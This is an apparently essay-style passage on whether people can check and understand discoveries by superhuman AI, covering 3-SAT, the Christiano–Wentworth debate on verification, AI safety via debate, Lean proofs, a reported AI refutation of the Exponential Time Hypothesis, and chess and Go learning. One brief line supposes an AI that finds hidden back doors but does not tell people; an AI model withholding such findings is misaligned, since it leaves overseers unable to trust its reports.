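This is a remarkable improvement in three years, and it counts against the view that molecules are too complicated to design on a computer. For some targets, a designer can now expect the first attempt to work. Smalley said that an assembler would need something very much like an enzyme, and people have begun to design enzymes too. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington described new enzymes that carry out a reaction with several steps. The group selected them by modelling each enzyme's active site at every step of the reaction.

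But the failures were concentrated on certain targets. If each of Chai's designs had had an independent 16% chance of working, the chance that all 20 would fail for a given target would have been 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. In fact, about half the targets had no successful design. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and when one design failed, the others tended to fail for the same reason. An AI that skips testing and builds its ten best guesses at once may therefore still fail, because all ten may share a mistake.

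Sticking to something is also the simplest job a protein can do. A factory works only if all of its many parts work, so the parts' chances of working multiply. If each of ten parts has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all ten work the first time is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Without spares, a machine with 100 parts that are each 99% reliable has a 37% chance of working.

A single round of tests would greatly improve these odds. If the AI could order 20 designs for each of the ten parts and keep the ones that worked, it would almost certainly get a full set, provided that the designs didn't share their mistakes. It would still have to find out whether the ten parts worked together. The same question remained about the bombs of 1945 after the laboratory had tested their parts.

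## Checking a discovery one could not have made

A person who could never have designed a protein can still read the laboratory result that shows whether it sticks to its target. Where checking is this much easier than finding, people could test each of a superintelligence's discoveries and keep those that passed, without worrying about where they came from. AI systems now produce mathematics that people can use in roughly this way. But some things are harder to check than to make, and nobody can check certain theories of physics without new observations.

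### A puzzle about four guests

Suppose you are planning a party, and the four people you might invite have made it complicated:

- Ana comes only if Dan comes.
- Bo and Dan can't both come.
- Cleo comes only if Ana comes.
- If Dan comes, Bo or Cleo must come too.
- Cleo or Dan must come.

Of the 2⁴ = 16 possible guest lists, only the one with everybody except Bo satisfies all five rules. You can check this list against the rules in a few seconds, but most people take longer to find it.

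This is a small example of what computer scientists call 3-SAT. Each rule contains up to three simple conditions, at least one of which must hold. For instance, the fourth rule means that Bo comes, or Cleo comes, or Dan stays away. In *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, Port uses a similar party to explain how quickly the problem grows. Ten guests allow more than 1,000 lists, and 266 allow more than there are atoms in the known universe, but checking one list still only means reading through the rules.

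A clever method doesn't have to try every list. If Dan stays away, Cleo must come, so Ana must come, so Dan must come after all. That contradiction gets rid of eight lists at once. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), the best method known in August 2026 needed about 1.307ⁿ steps for *n* guests. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps for 100 guests, which a computer can manage, and about 10¹¹⁶ for 1,000 guests, which no computer ever will. (These figures are for the worst puzzles. Software solves many much larger ones easily.)

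Checking is easy only when the answer is a list that works. If somebody tells you that no list works for your 1,000 guests, nobody knows a short way to check that claim in every case.

### P versus NP

Computer scientists call a task easy if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of problems that are easy to solve, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaws and Sudoku as examples of problems in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

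3-SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, because a computer can quickly rewrite any other NP problem as a 3-SAT puzzle. A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore be a fast method for every problem in NP. It would break most encryption and find any mathematical proof short enough to write out in full.

Most computer scientists think that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, there are puzzles that even a superintelligence couldn't solve in a reasonable time, although somebody with a laptop could check a solution.

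Problems sometimes turn out to be easier than they looked. MIT Technology Review gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Mathematicians had known since the mid-1970s that this problem was in NP, but three computer scientists in Kanpur didn't prove that it was also in P until 2002.

### Christiano and Wentworth

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks that evaluating work is usually much easier than producing it, in research as well as in puzzles. Scientists constantly recognise and use good ideas that they would never have had themselves. If only the discoverer could judge a discovery, science would hardly progress. So people should be able to get a lot of useful research out of AI systems that are better at research than they are.

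People could also have AIs help with the checking. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose one AI claims that no guest list works. If that is false, its opponent can win by producing a list that works. Similarly, a judge who can't tell who is winning a chess game can watch both sides play their best moves until one is checkmated. In an idealised version of debate, a judge who can do only easy calculations could settle a class of problems probably far larger than NP. But both AIs must argue perfectly, and the judge must be able to tell who has won at the end.

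*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a 2022 post by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies to the general claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one. He argues that people get this intuition from NP, which computer scientists define as the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't surprising that checking is easy there.

Wentworth's counterexample is the problem of finding a program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can check, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

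Wentworth is right, and no amount of intelligence gets around Turing's proof. But the checker in this example has to deal with any program, whereas a customer can refuse every program that arrives without a proof that it stops. The AI then has the hard job of supplying that proof. The real disagreement between Christiano and Wentworth is over how much valuable work can come in a form that people can check.

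Wentworth also gives an everyday example, the portable air conditioner. Models with a single hose cool themselves with air from the room and blow it outside, so warm air leaks into the house to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and give it a good review, without noticing the effect on the other rooms. Christiano disputed how much worse these models are, but Wentworth's point is that owning a machine and using it every day doesn't guarantee that buyers will spot its fault.

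### Checking a proof

People find even ordinary mathematical proofs hard to check, though proofs should be Christiano's best case. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published what it took to be a proof that P and NP are different. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the argument fell far short of a proof because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible ways of solving the puzzles it considered. Allender (2025), in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem*, remembers regularly receiving papers like this as the editor of another journal. Referees were sometimes so hard to find that Allender refereed the papers instead.

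AI-written proofs can be even harder to check. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes how an AI solved one of the researcher's own open problems. The proof looked well written, but it gave little intuition and introduced a lot of notation. The researcher decided that it would be easier to prove the result again from scratch than to check the AI's proof, though it helped to know which way the answer went.

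Lean avoids this trouble because it checks proofs without relying on intuition. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes how OpenAI's model Sol, steered by Boris Alexeev, wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks to formalise a single result, a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Nobody has to read all of those lines, because the part of Lean that people have to trust, the kernel, is a fairly small program that checks every step against a fixed set of rules.

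### Checking a program

Checking one of a program's answers is different from checking the program itself. If a program sorts a million names, you can go through the result and see that it is in order, but you can't do this for every list the program might be given.

Binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list, checks the middle, throws away the half that can't contain the item, and repeats. In the book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley argued carefully that the method was correct. Joshua Bloch wrote a version for the programming language Java, and reported in 2006 that it had contained an error for about nine years. To find the middle, the program added two positions and halved the sum. In a list of more than about a billion items, the sum could be too large to store as an ordinary whole number. Bentley's argument was about whole numbers in mathematics, which have no maximum.

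Unlike that error, some flaws are planted deliberately. In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan hid a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems rely on, after spending about two years winning the trust of its volunteer maintainer. Andres Freund, an engineer, found it because logging in took half a second longer than it should have.

This supports Wentworth, since a checker has to look everywhere to catch an author who needs only one unwatched place to hide something. But once Freund had pointed to the right place, others could quickly confirm the back door was there. An AI good at finding such places would make Christiano's approach much more practical, provided it told people about them.

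### Checking a drug

Researchers can test a drug in a clinical trial without understanding how it works. They give it to half the patients at random and compare what happens in the two groups. They could test a drug designed by a superintelligence in the same way.

Trials are slow and miss rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, the chance that none of them is affected is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. If ten million people then take the drug, about 1,000 of them will have liver failure.

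Trials also miss harms that take a long time to appear. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, doctors found that it had caused a rare cancer in some of those women's daughters. Even if a designer came up with a new drug in an afternoon, a checker with no theory of how it works could need decades to rule out such a harm.

### 722 manuscripts

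Mathematics has turned out to be the field where AI systems can produce discoveries fastest and people can check them most reliably. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, wrote in a blog post the next day that they contained 372 results, out of about 4,000 problems the company had tried. The model used about three hours of heavy computing for each problem it solved.

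One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous statement about which problems stay hard even if you only want an approximate solution. Aaronson wrote that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. Many mathematicians regard this lack of understanding as the more serious problem. Henry Yuen had left another of the problems open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen gave the AI's proof the benefit of the doubt because somebody had reportedly formalised it in Lean, but still needed time to digest it.

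About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. Aaronson says the withdrawn results included partial progress on the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Three out of 722 is less than half a percent, but this counts only errors found within a day. A sign error can't survive in a complete formal proof, because the proof-checking program would reject the step. For the papers without Lean code, people have to rely on careful reading or on an AI formalising them later.

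Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from a list of Erdős's questions. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found the solutions in already published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, explained that "open" on the list only meant that he didn't know of a solution.

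### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, AI systems found something that many computer scientists had thought didn't exist. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. According to ETH, there is some constant *ε* greater than zero such that no method can solve every 3-SAT puzzle with *n* variables (guests, in the party version) in

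*O*(2^(*εn*)) steps,

where *O* allows for a constant factor. The record of 1.307ⁿ is the same as 2^(0.386*n*), so researchers had got the number in front of *n* down to 0.386. If ETH were true, they might improve this further, but they would eventually hit a floor somewhere above zero.

Nobody had proved that the lower limit on running time existed. People believed in it largely because everyone who had looked for a faster method had failed. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Vyas and Williams, 2020) describes how a stronger hypothesis arose in much the same way. Every known approach to a family of these puzzles gave the same kind of running time, so people guessed that no approach could do better.

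On 16 October 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a method that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI checked the proof in Lean the next day. According to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, three researchers then spent ten days making it more readable. OpenAI published it on 26 October. A few hours later Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, a refutation that its own model had found, also on 16 October and also with a Lean proof.

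Ryan Williams of MIT, who co-wrote both the reply to the false proof and the 2020 paper, had publicly doubted ETH for years. He says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt "vindicated". Impagliazzo was less pleased and would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain how they had thought of it.

### How the algorithm works

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains the method. The algorithm counts the solutions to a puzzle, which also settles whether there are any. It first turns the puzzle into a network of *K* nodes, in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. You can think of the nodes as committees, where each pair has to agree on the answers to some yes-or-no questions. Each committee has a table that gives a number for every possible set of its own answers. The algorithm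 has to multiply together one number from each table, and add up these products over all the ways the committees could agree.

The algorithm turns the requirement that the committees agree into a sum of many terms, some added and some subtracted, because going through every combination would be as slow as trying every guest list. Each term is quick to calculate if the steps are done in the right order, which differs from term to term. The algorithm then merges groups of nodes and repeats the whole process on the smaller network.

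Each extra level squares the number of nodes, *K*, that the method can handle and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. The exponent measures the resources used per shared bit. Two levels therefore halve the exponent but raise the number of nodes to the fourth power. If you started with 10 nodes, you would need 10,000 to halve the exponent, 10¹⁶ to halve it again and 10⁶⁴ to halve it a third time. Squaring *K* doubles log *K*, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log *K*).

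This is where the square root in the final result comes from. Both companies' algorithms take

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))) steps.

As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) approaches zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *εn* for any positive *ε*, and ETH is false. But the ratio shrinks very slowly. With a million variables and logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.97, before multiplying by the constant hidden in the *O*.

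Majdoddin calculated how large a puzzle would have to be before Anthropic's algorithm beat the best earlier methods. For general 3-SAT, the published version would need at least about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. Several improvements lower this to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹), a number that would take about a gigabyte just to write in binary. The main version of OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every possibility until there are at least 2^(1.09 × 10¹⁰) variables. Puzzles this large wouldn't fit in the observable universe, so even a superintelligence would have no practical use for these algorithms as they stand.

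Somebody might find a better algorithm, and Impagliazzo points out that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough. But Majdoddin estimates that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid as Anthropic's could outperform existing methods with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a practical method would need a substantially different idea.

### What the refutation changed

Anthropic counted more than 800 published papers that had assumed ETH, according to Interia. A typical one proves that a fast method for some other problem would give a fast method for 3-SAT, and concludes that the other problem must be hard. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov thought the refutation could affect about 50 of his own papers.

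Most of the damage looks repairable. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a slightly weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. In its equivalent 3-SAT form, it rules out running times of 2^(*n*^(1−*ε*)) for every *ε* above zero, such as 2^(*n*^0.99). The new algorithms don't contradict it, because they divide the *n* in the exponent by only √(log *n*), which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*.

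Suppose you want a round trip that visits every town exactly once, on a map where no roads cross. You can convert a 3-SAT puzzle of size *s* into such a map with about *s*² towns. A method that found the trip in 2^(*n*^0.49) steps for *n* towns would therefore solve the puzzle in about 2^(*s*^0.98) steps, because (*s*²)^0.49 = *s*^0.98. The 1990 hypothesis rules that out. With ETH, researchers could say that the exponent in the number of steps had to grow at least as fast as √*n*. Now they can say only that it has to grow at least as fast as any power of *n* below one half, which is nearly the same for most purposes.

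Anyone who had listed ETH as a limit on every possible intelligence would still have been wrong. The evidence for it was that clever people had looked for a shortcut and not found one, which is also most of Stephen Wolfram's evidence that certain cellular automata have no shortcuts. Turing's result about whether programs stop is much safer because he proved it.

The refutation of ETH does not show that limits like this are usually wrong. ETH was always a conjecture, and a leading expert had doubted it. The refutation also leaves intact a more practical prediction, that nobody will find a fast way to solve the worst puzzles with 1,000 variables.

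### What a formal proof certifies

When Lean accepts a proof, people can be very confident that the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. They still have to check that it is the theorem they wanted to prove.

Suppose you want to check that a program sorts lists correctly, and you ask for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is in order. You also have to require that the output contains the same items as the input. That mistake is easy to spot, but mistakes involving definitions can be subtler. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0, and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. Someone who overlooks this may write a statement that doesn't mean what they think it does.

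A machine-checked proof also depends on its axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Mintpath's package *p-neq-np-lean* advertises a machine-verified proof that P and NP are different, which is still an open problem. Mintpath points out that the package contains no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. But it does add two axioms, which Mintpath describes as classical results with published proofs. If either were false as written, the conclusion might be worthless, because a false axiom can introduce a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

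OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has a harmless mismatch of this kind. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version establishes a slightly slower running time than the paper does, though one still fast enough to refute ETH. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams agreed to examine the work, but according to Enter.co they asked people not to treat their involvement as certification. Lean had already checked the steps, but somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the hypothesis that people had in mind. Impagliazzo and Paturi are well placed to do this because they proposed the hypothesis.

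Comparing statements is usually much less work than reading a proof. The definition of 3-SAT and a bound on the running time take up perhaps a page, however long the proof is. This works because computer scientists know exactly what they mean by 3-SAT, whereas nobody knows how to state in Lean that a drug is safe.

### A theory without observations

Lean would be much less help with Venkatesa Chandrasekaran's AI-assisted theory of quantum gravity. With enough effort, someone could put the calculations into Lean and correct any mistakes. The corrected theory might still be false, because a different theory that fits the same observations could be true instead.

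On the day it published the ETH refutation, OpenAI also announced a result that Enter.co describes as a proof that certain four-dimensional quantum field theories exist, meaning that they are mathematically well defined. One of the simplest such theories describes a world with gluons but no quarks. It can be consistent, but it doesn't describe our world, where experiments in the late 1960s found evidence of quarks inside protons.

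Consistency can still be a very good guide when few theories satisfy it. Paul Dirac wanted an equation for the electron that fitted both quantum mechanics and special relativity, and found one in 1928. It led him to predict a particle like the electron but with the opposite charge, which Carl Anderson found in 1932. A superintelligence might get further with this method than people have.

But physicists have also been wrong about theories that looked just as good. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed an elegant theory that combined three of the four known forces. It implied that protons occasionally decay, and physicists estimated that they last roughly 10³¹ years on average. Since 3,300 tonnes of water contain about 10³³ protons, about 100 should decay in that much water each year. In the 1980s physicists watched huge tanks of water deep underground and didn't see the decays.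 They had to give up the simplest version of the theory, although its mathematics was sound.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more general version of this argument. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes him as writing that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge that only observation and experiment can provide. This is true of discovering the laws of nature but not of mathematics, where the models that refuted ETH needed no new observations.

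Observations that could test theories of quantum gravity are unusually hard to get. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than those reached at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. Physicists have proposed a much smaller experiment to test whether gravity can entangle two tiny masses. In a theory by the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, gravity is not a quantum force and couldn't entangle them, so a positive result would count against his theory. But string theory and most of its rivals all predict a positive result, so the experiment wouldn't show which of them is right.

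## Whether people can understand what machines find

The proof checker Lean can certify a proof that no mathematician understands, and a trial can show that a drug works when no doctor knows why. People could therefore check and use a superintelligence's discoveries without understanding them. Some philosophers think people would often have to do this, because every kind of mind has concepts it can't form. Others think people could understand anything a superintelligence understood, given enough time. Chess and Go players have already had to learn from programs much stronger than themselves, and their experience provides some evidence on this question.

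### Using, following and grasping

The first n odd numbers always add up to n²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Somebody who knows only this rule can work out that the first hundred odd numbers add up to 100², or 10,000.

Following a proof that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*² takes more knowledge. Suppose the rule holds for some *n*. The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and adding it to *n*² gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so the rule also holds for the next total. It holds for the first odd number, so it holds for all of them. Anyone who remembers some algebra can check each step but may still not see why the rule is true.

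A square of coins shows why the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². If the square has *n* coins on each side, you make the next larger one by adding a row along the top, a column down one side and a coin in the corner. That takes 2*n* + 1 coins, so each odd number is one L-shaped layer of the square. Someone who understands this can also answer a new question, such as how to build up a cube. The layers of a cube with four blocks on each side contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks, which add up to 64, or 4³.

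The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks suggest a similar test for science. In their view, scientists understand a theory if they can see roughly what it implies without doing the exact calculation. An engineer who understands air conditioners knows, without using an equation, that one with a refrigerant leak will stop cooling.

Mario Krenn, whose programs design physics experiments, says in stol.it's *Künstliche Intelligenz schlägt neue Physik-Experimente vor* that he quickly sees the idea behind some of the designs. Often, though, he can confirm by calculation that a design works better than earlier ones but can't put into words why.

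### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave cognitive closure its usual definition in the 1989 article *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A kind of mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never enable it to grasp that property. A monkey's mind, for example, is closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons are still real, so McGinn thinks something can be beyond human understanding without being strange in itself.

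McGinn suggests that humans can't understand whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. You learn about your own consciousness by introspection, which doesn't show you how your brain works. Scanners and microscopes show the brain but not the experience. Scientists often infer hidden things from what they observe, but McGinn thinks observations of the brain will only ever lead them to more physical concepts.

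One could object that scientists have already connected two things that people knew in different ways. People knew heat by touch and moving objects by sight, and 19th-century physicists worked out that heat is the motion of molecules. McGinn's defenders reply that the physicists explained what heat is but not what it feels like, which is the part that matters here.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argues more broadly that biology limits mental abilities, just as the genes that make an embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but they can't learn one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered junction. He distinguishes problems, which people may eventually solve, from mysteries, which human minds aren't built to solve.

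Chomsky thinks physics may already contain something people cannot understand. Before Newton, scientists wanted to explain the world as a machine whose parts push on each other. Newton's gravity acts across empty space with nothing pushing, which Newton found absurd. According to Chomsky, scientists never made this intelligible, so they gave up on understanding the world itself and settled for theories they could understand.

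It would be surprising if evolution had produced a mind with no limits. But neither McGinn nor Chomsky can show where the human limit is. People haven't yet explained consciousness, but for most of history they couldn't explain heredity either. Comparing people to rats is also doubtful, because children learn at school what a prime number is and nobody can teach this to a rat.

People who have not been taught a subject can look as if they could never understand it. Bigganchinta, in a Bangla article on whether AI will upend physics as it has mathematics, reports a fear among experts that people will soon be unable to understand what computers prove. It compares their position to that of Isaac Newton faced with 21st-century mathematics. Newton would certainly be lost at first, but he would presumably do well after a few years at a university.

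### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people could understand anything. He starts from the theory of computation. A cheap laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can too, because Alan Turing based his mathematical model of a computer on a person doing sums by hand.

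Deutsch argues that people create explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, and that no mind could have a fundamentally better method. A superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but people could use computers to make up the difference. He concludes that humans are "universal explainers".

Deutsch thinks that abilities like explanation often arrive all at once. People could in practice write only fairly small numbers with tally marks or Roman numerals, but they could write any number once they had ten digits whose value depends on their position. Similarly, he thinks a mind is very limited until it can explain some things, and then it can in principle explain everything. This is his answer to comparisons with rats and monkeys, which he doesn't think can explain anything.

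Deutsch also thinks that believing in a world beyond human explanation amounts to believing in the supernatural. This is less convincing, because something can be permanently beyond a creature's understanding without being supernatural, as tin openers are for dogs.

### From computing to understanding

The argument's weak point is its assumption that someone who can carry out a computation can also understand it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to copy out sensible answers without understanding the questions or the answers.

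Some philosophers reply that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the person in the room still does not. Somebody who worked through a superintelligence's thoughts on paper would likewise follow each step and get the right result, but only the superintelligence they were simulating would understand why it was right.

They would also need a lot of time. GPT-1900, the small language model trained on old texts, has 3.3 billion parameters, and producing one word or piece of a word takes about two calculations per parameter. Somebody who did one calculation every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 2,000 years to produce that word or piece of a word.

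Deutsch thinks understanding is a kind of computation, so a universal computer such as the brain can do it, though he doesn't claim that copying out calculations is the same as understanding. But a laptop can run any program only because somebody can install it. People can't install concepts in their brains and have to learn them by studying. The theory of computation doesn't show that study can take a person from what they know now to every possible concept.

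Another difficulty is that most people can keep only about four separate things in mind at once. They can write the rest down, but they can't see how a hundred facts fit together if they have to look them up one at a time. People partly get around this by learning to treat several things as one. A chess master remembers a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, while a beginner sees 25 separate pieces. People might be able to understand most of a superintelligence's ideas this way, but only if the ideas divide into groups that make sense on their own.

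### Rules too long to state

The obstacle to understanding might also be in nature rather than in the human brain. The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude* that human science depends on reducing phenomena to short formulas, such as the conservation of momentum, that are easy to use and pass on. But some regularities may be reliable and useful even if no short formula describes them. Smith's example is language, since people built programs that write fluent English without finding simple laws for how to do it.

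Smith expects AI to find more patterns like this, perhaps in biology and materials science, but doubts AI could explain them to people. He compares people to a dog, which will never understand quantum mechanics.

The genetics of height is probably a pattern too complex for people to grasp in full. In 2022 geneticists reported about 12,000 places in human DNA where small differences are linked to height. Together these differences account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European descent. Nobody could learn the whole list, and a shorter one predicts height less well.

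But geneticists understand what kind of rule it is: many genes each make a tiny difference, and the differences add up. This counts against the comparison with the dog, which doesn't understand even the general idea of quantum mechanics. People can grasp the form of a rule and leave the details to a computer, though some long rules may have no simple form.

Besides being easier for people to remember, short theories can point to things nobody has observed. *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an essay in the online science magazine Asimov Press, gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations. The equations implied the existence of undetected waves that later made radio possible. According to the essay, a system trained only to predict the known measurements might have done so perfectly and never found radio.

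That may underestimate a superintelligence, which could also look for short theories that it could teach people. Smith's worry applies to the subjects where no short theory exists.

### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself, so it is a good test of whether a machine's ideas are alien to people. In many ways its ideas are familiar, because researchers found many human chess concepts in its network, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. Some concepts are apparently so useful in chess that a very different kind of player discovers them too.

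In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. They assumed that a concept is a set of weights for these numbers, and that the weighted sum is high for positions where the concept is present.

To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for weights *v* that satisfied

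*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) for every move *t*.

Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the list of numbers after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻(*t*) is the list after *t* moves of a worse one. The dot means multiplying each weight by its matching number and adding the results. For instance, if AlphaZero's pieces have more room in the preferred line, the weights might measure room. Many sets of weights fit, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which makes most weights zero. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

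Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept they found was useful for teaching. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one, trained it on example positions for a concept, and tested it on other examples. They then compared the result with training on random positions. They discarded 97.6% of the concepts at this step.

The researchers then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about one concept in 57 passed both tests.

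### Four grandmasters

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the world's best players. Each worked on three or four concepts. For each concept, they tried to solve four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried four new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Extra puzzles solved |
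|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

(Schut and colleagues give only the percentages and don't identify the players. The counts follow from the number of puzzles each player saw.)

In one puzzle, the natural move was to develop a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and only then put it on the good square. The pawn's advance justified the apparently wasted move by weakening the opponent's king. In one line, this allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen, the most valuable piece, and come out ahead. The grandmaster had played the natural move and called AlphaZero's "clever" after seeing the solution. On new puzzles for the same concept, this player's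 score rose from zero to two out of four.

Another concept was to value space and active pieces over the number of pieces, which goes against what chess players normally learn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson on this concept and chose a different one afterwards.

All four players improved, from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the lessons had made no difference and the two sets of puzzles had been equally hard, an improvement this large would happen by luck about one time in 50. But the second set may have been easier, or the players may have learned only that the right answer was usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues describe no control group that tried the second set without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, although they made this kind of comparison for the student network. In the version published in 2025, they write more cautiously that the results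 "suggest an improvement".

The players' comments show that they partly understood the plans, and they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move before choosing another. But even the researchers found it hard to put the ideas into words. They describe one concept as roughly a matter of manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

The study provides little evidence about cognitive closure, because the researchers deliberately removed almost every concept that was hard to teach. They also looked only for concepts that fit a simple set of weights, and these mostly combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. The grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but nobody has tried to teach them the rest.

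### What Go players learned

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the researchers used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much it lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best move.

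The quality of professional Go play had hardly changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other strong programs appeared in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before 2016, moves that nobody had tried in the same sequence were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones on the team's quality index. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.09 points, even though familiar moves had improved too.

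Some players certainly memorised the programs' moves, but memorisation does not seem to explain all of the improvement. About 60% of the human moves differed from the program's first choice, and these improved as well. Moves between the 21st and the 50th also improved, although 99% of games are unique by the 21st move. Players also got better at answering an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendation, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

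Compared with the puzzles, this is better evidence that people can absorb a machine's ideas and apply them to new situations. But it is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in how professionals trained may have contributed. Shin and colleagues also looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. And players can develop a better feeling for good moves without being able to explain it, which is enough in Go but usually not in science.

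### The legibility problem

Asimov Press' essay *The Legibility Problem* is named for the risk that AI will produce scientific knowledge people cannot understand. The essay separates this from the problem of seeing what happens inside a neural network, because people might not understand the network's discoveries either.

Chess players already understand only part of what their programs find. The organisers of the World Computer Chess Championship ended the series after the 2024 event because they saw no real research value in making unbeatable programs stronger. Grandmasters study the programs' moves and play better than any earlier generation, but they also trust many moves they can't explain.

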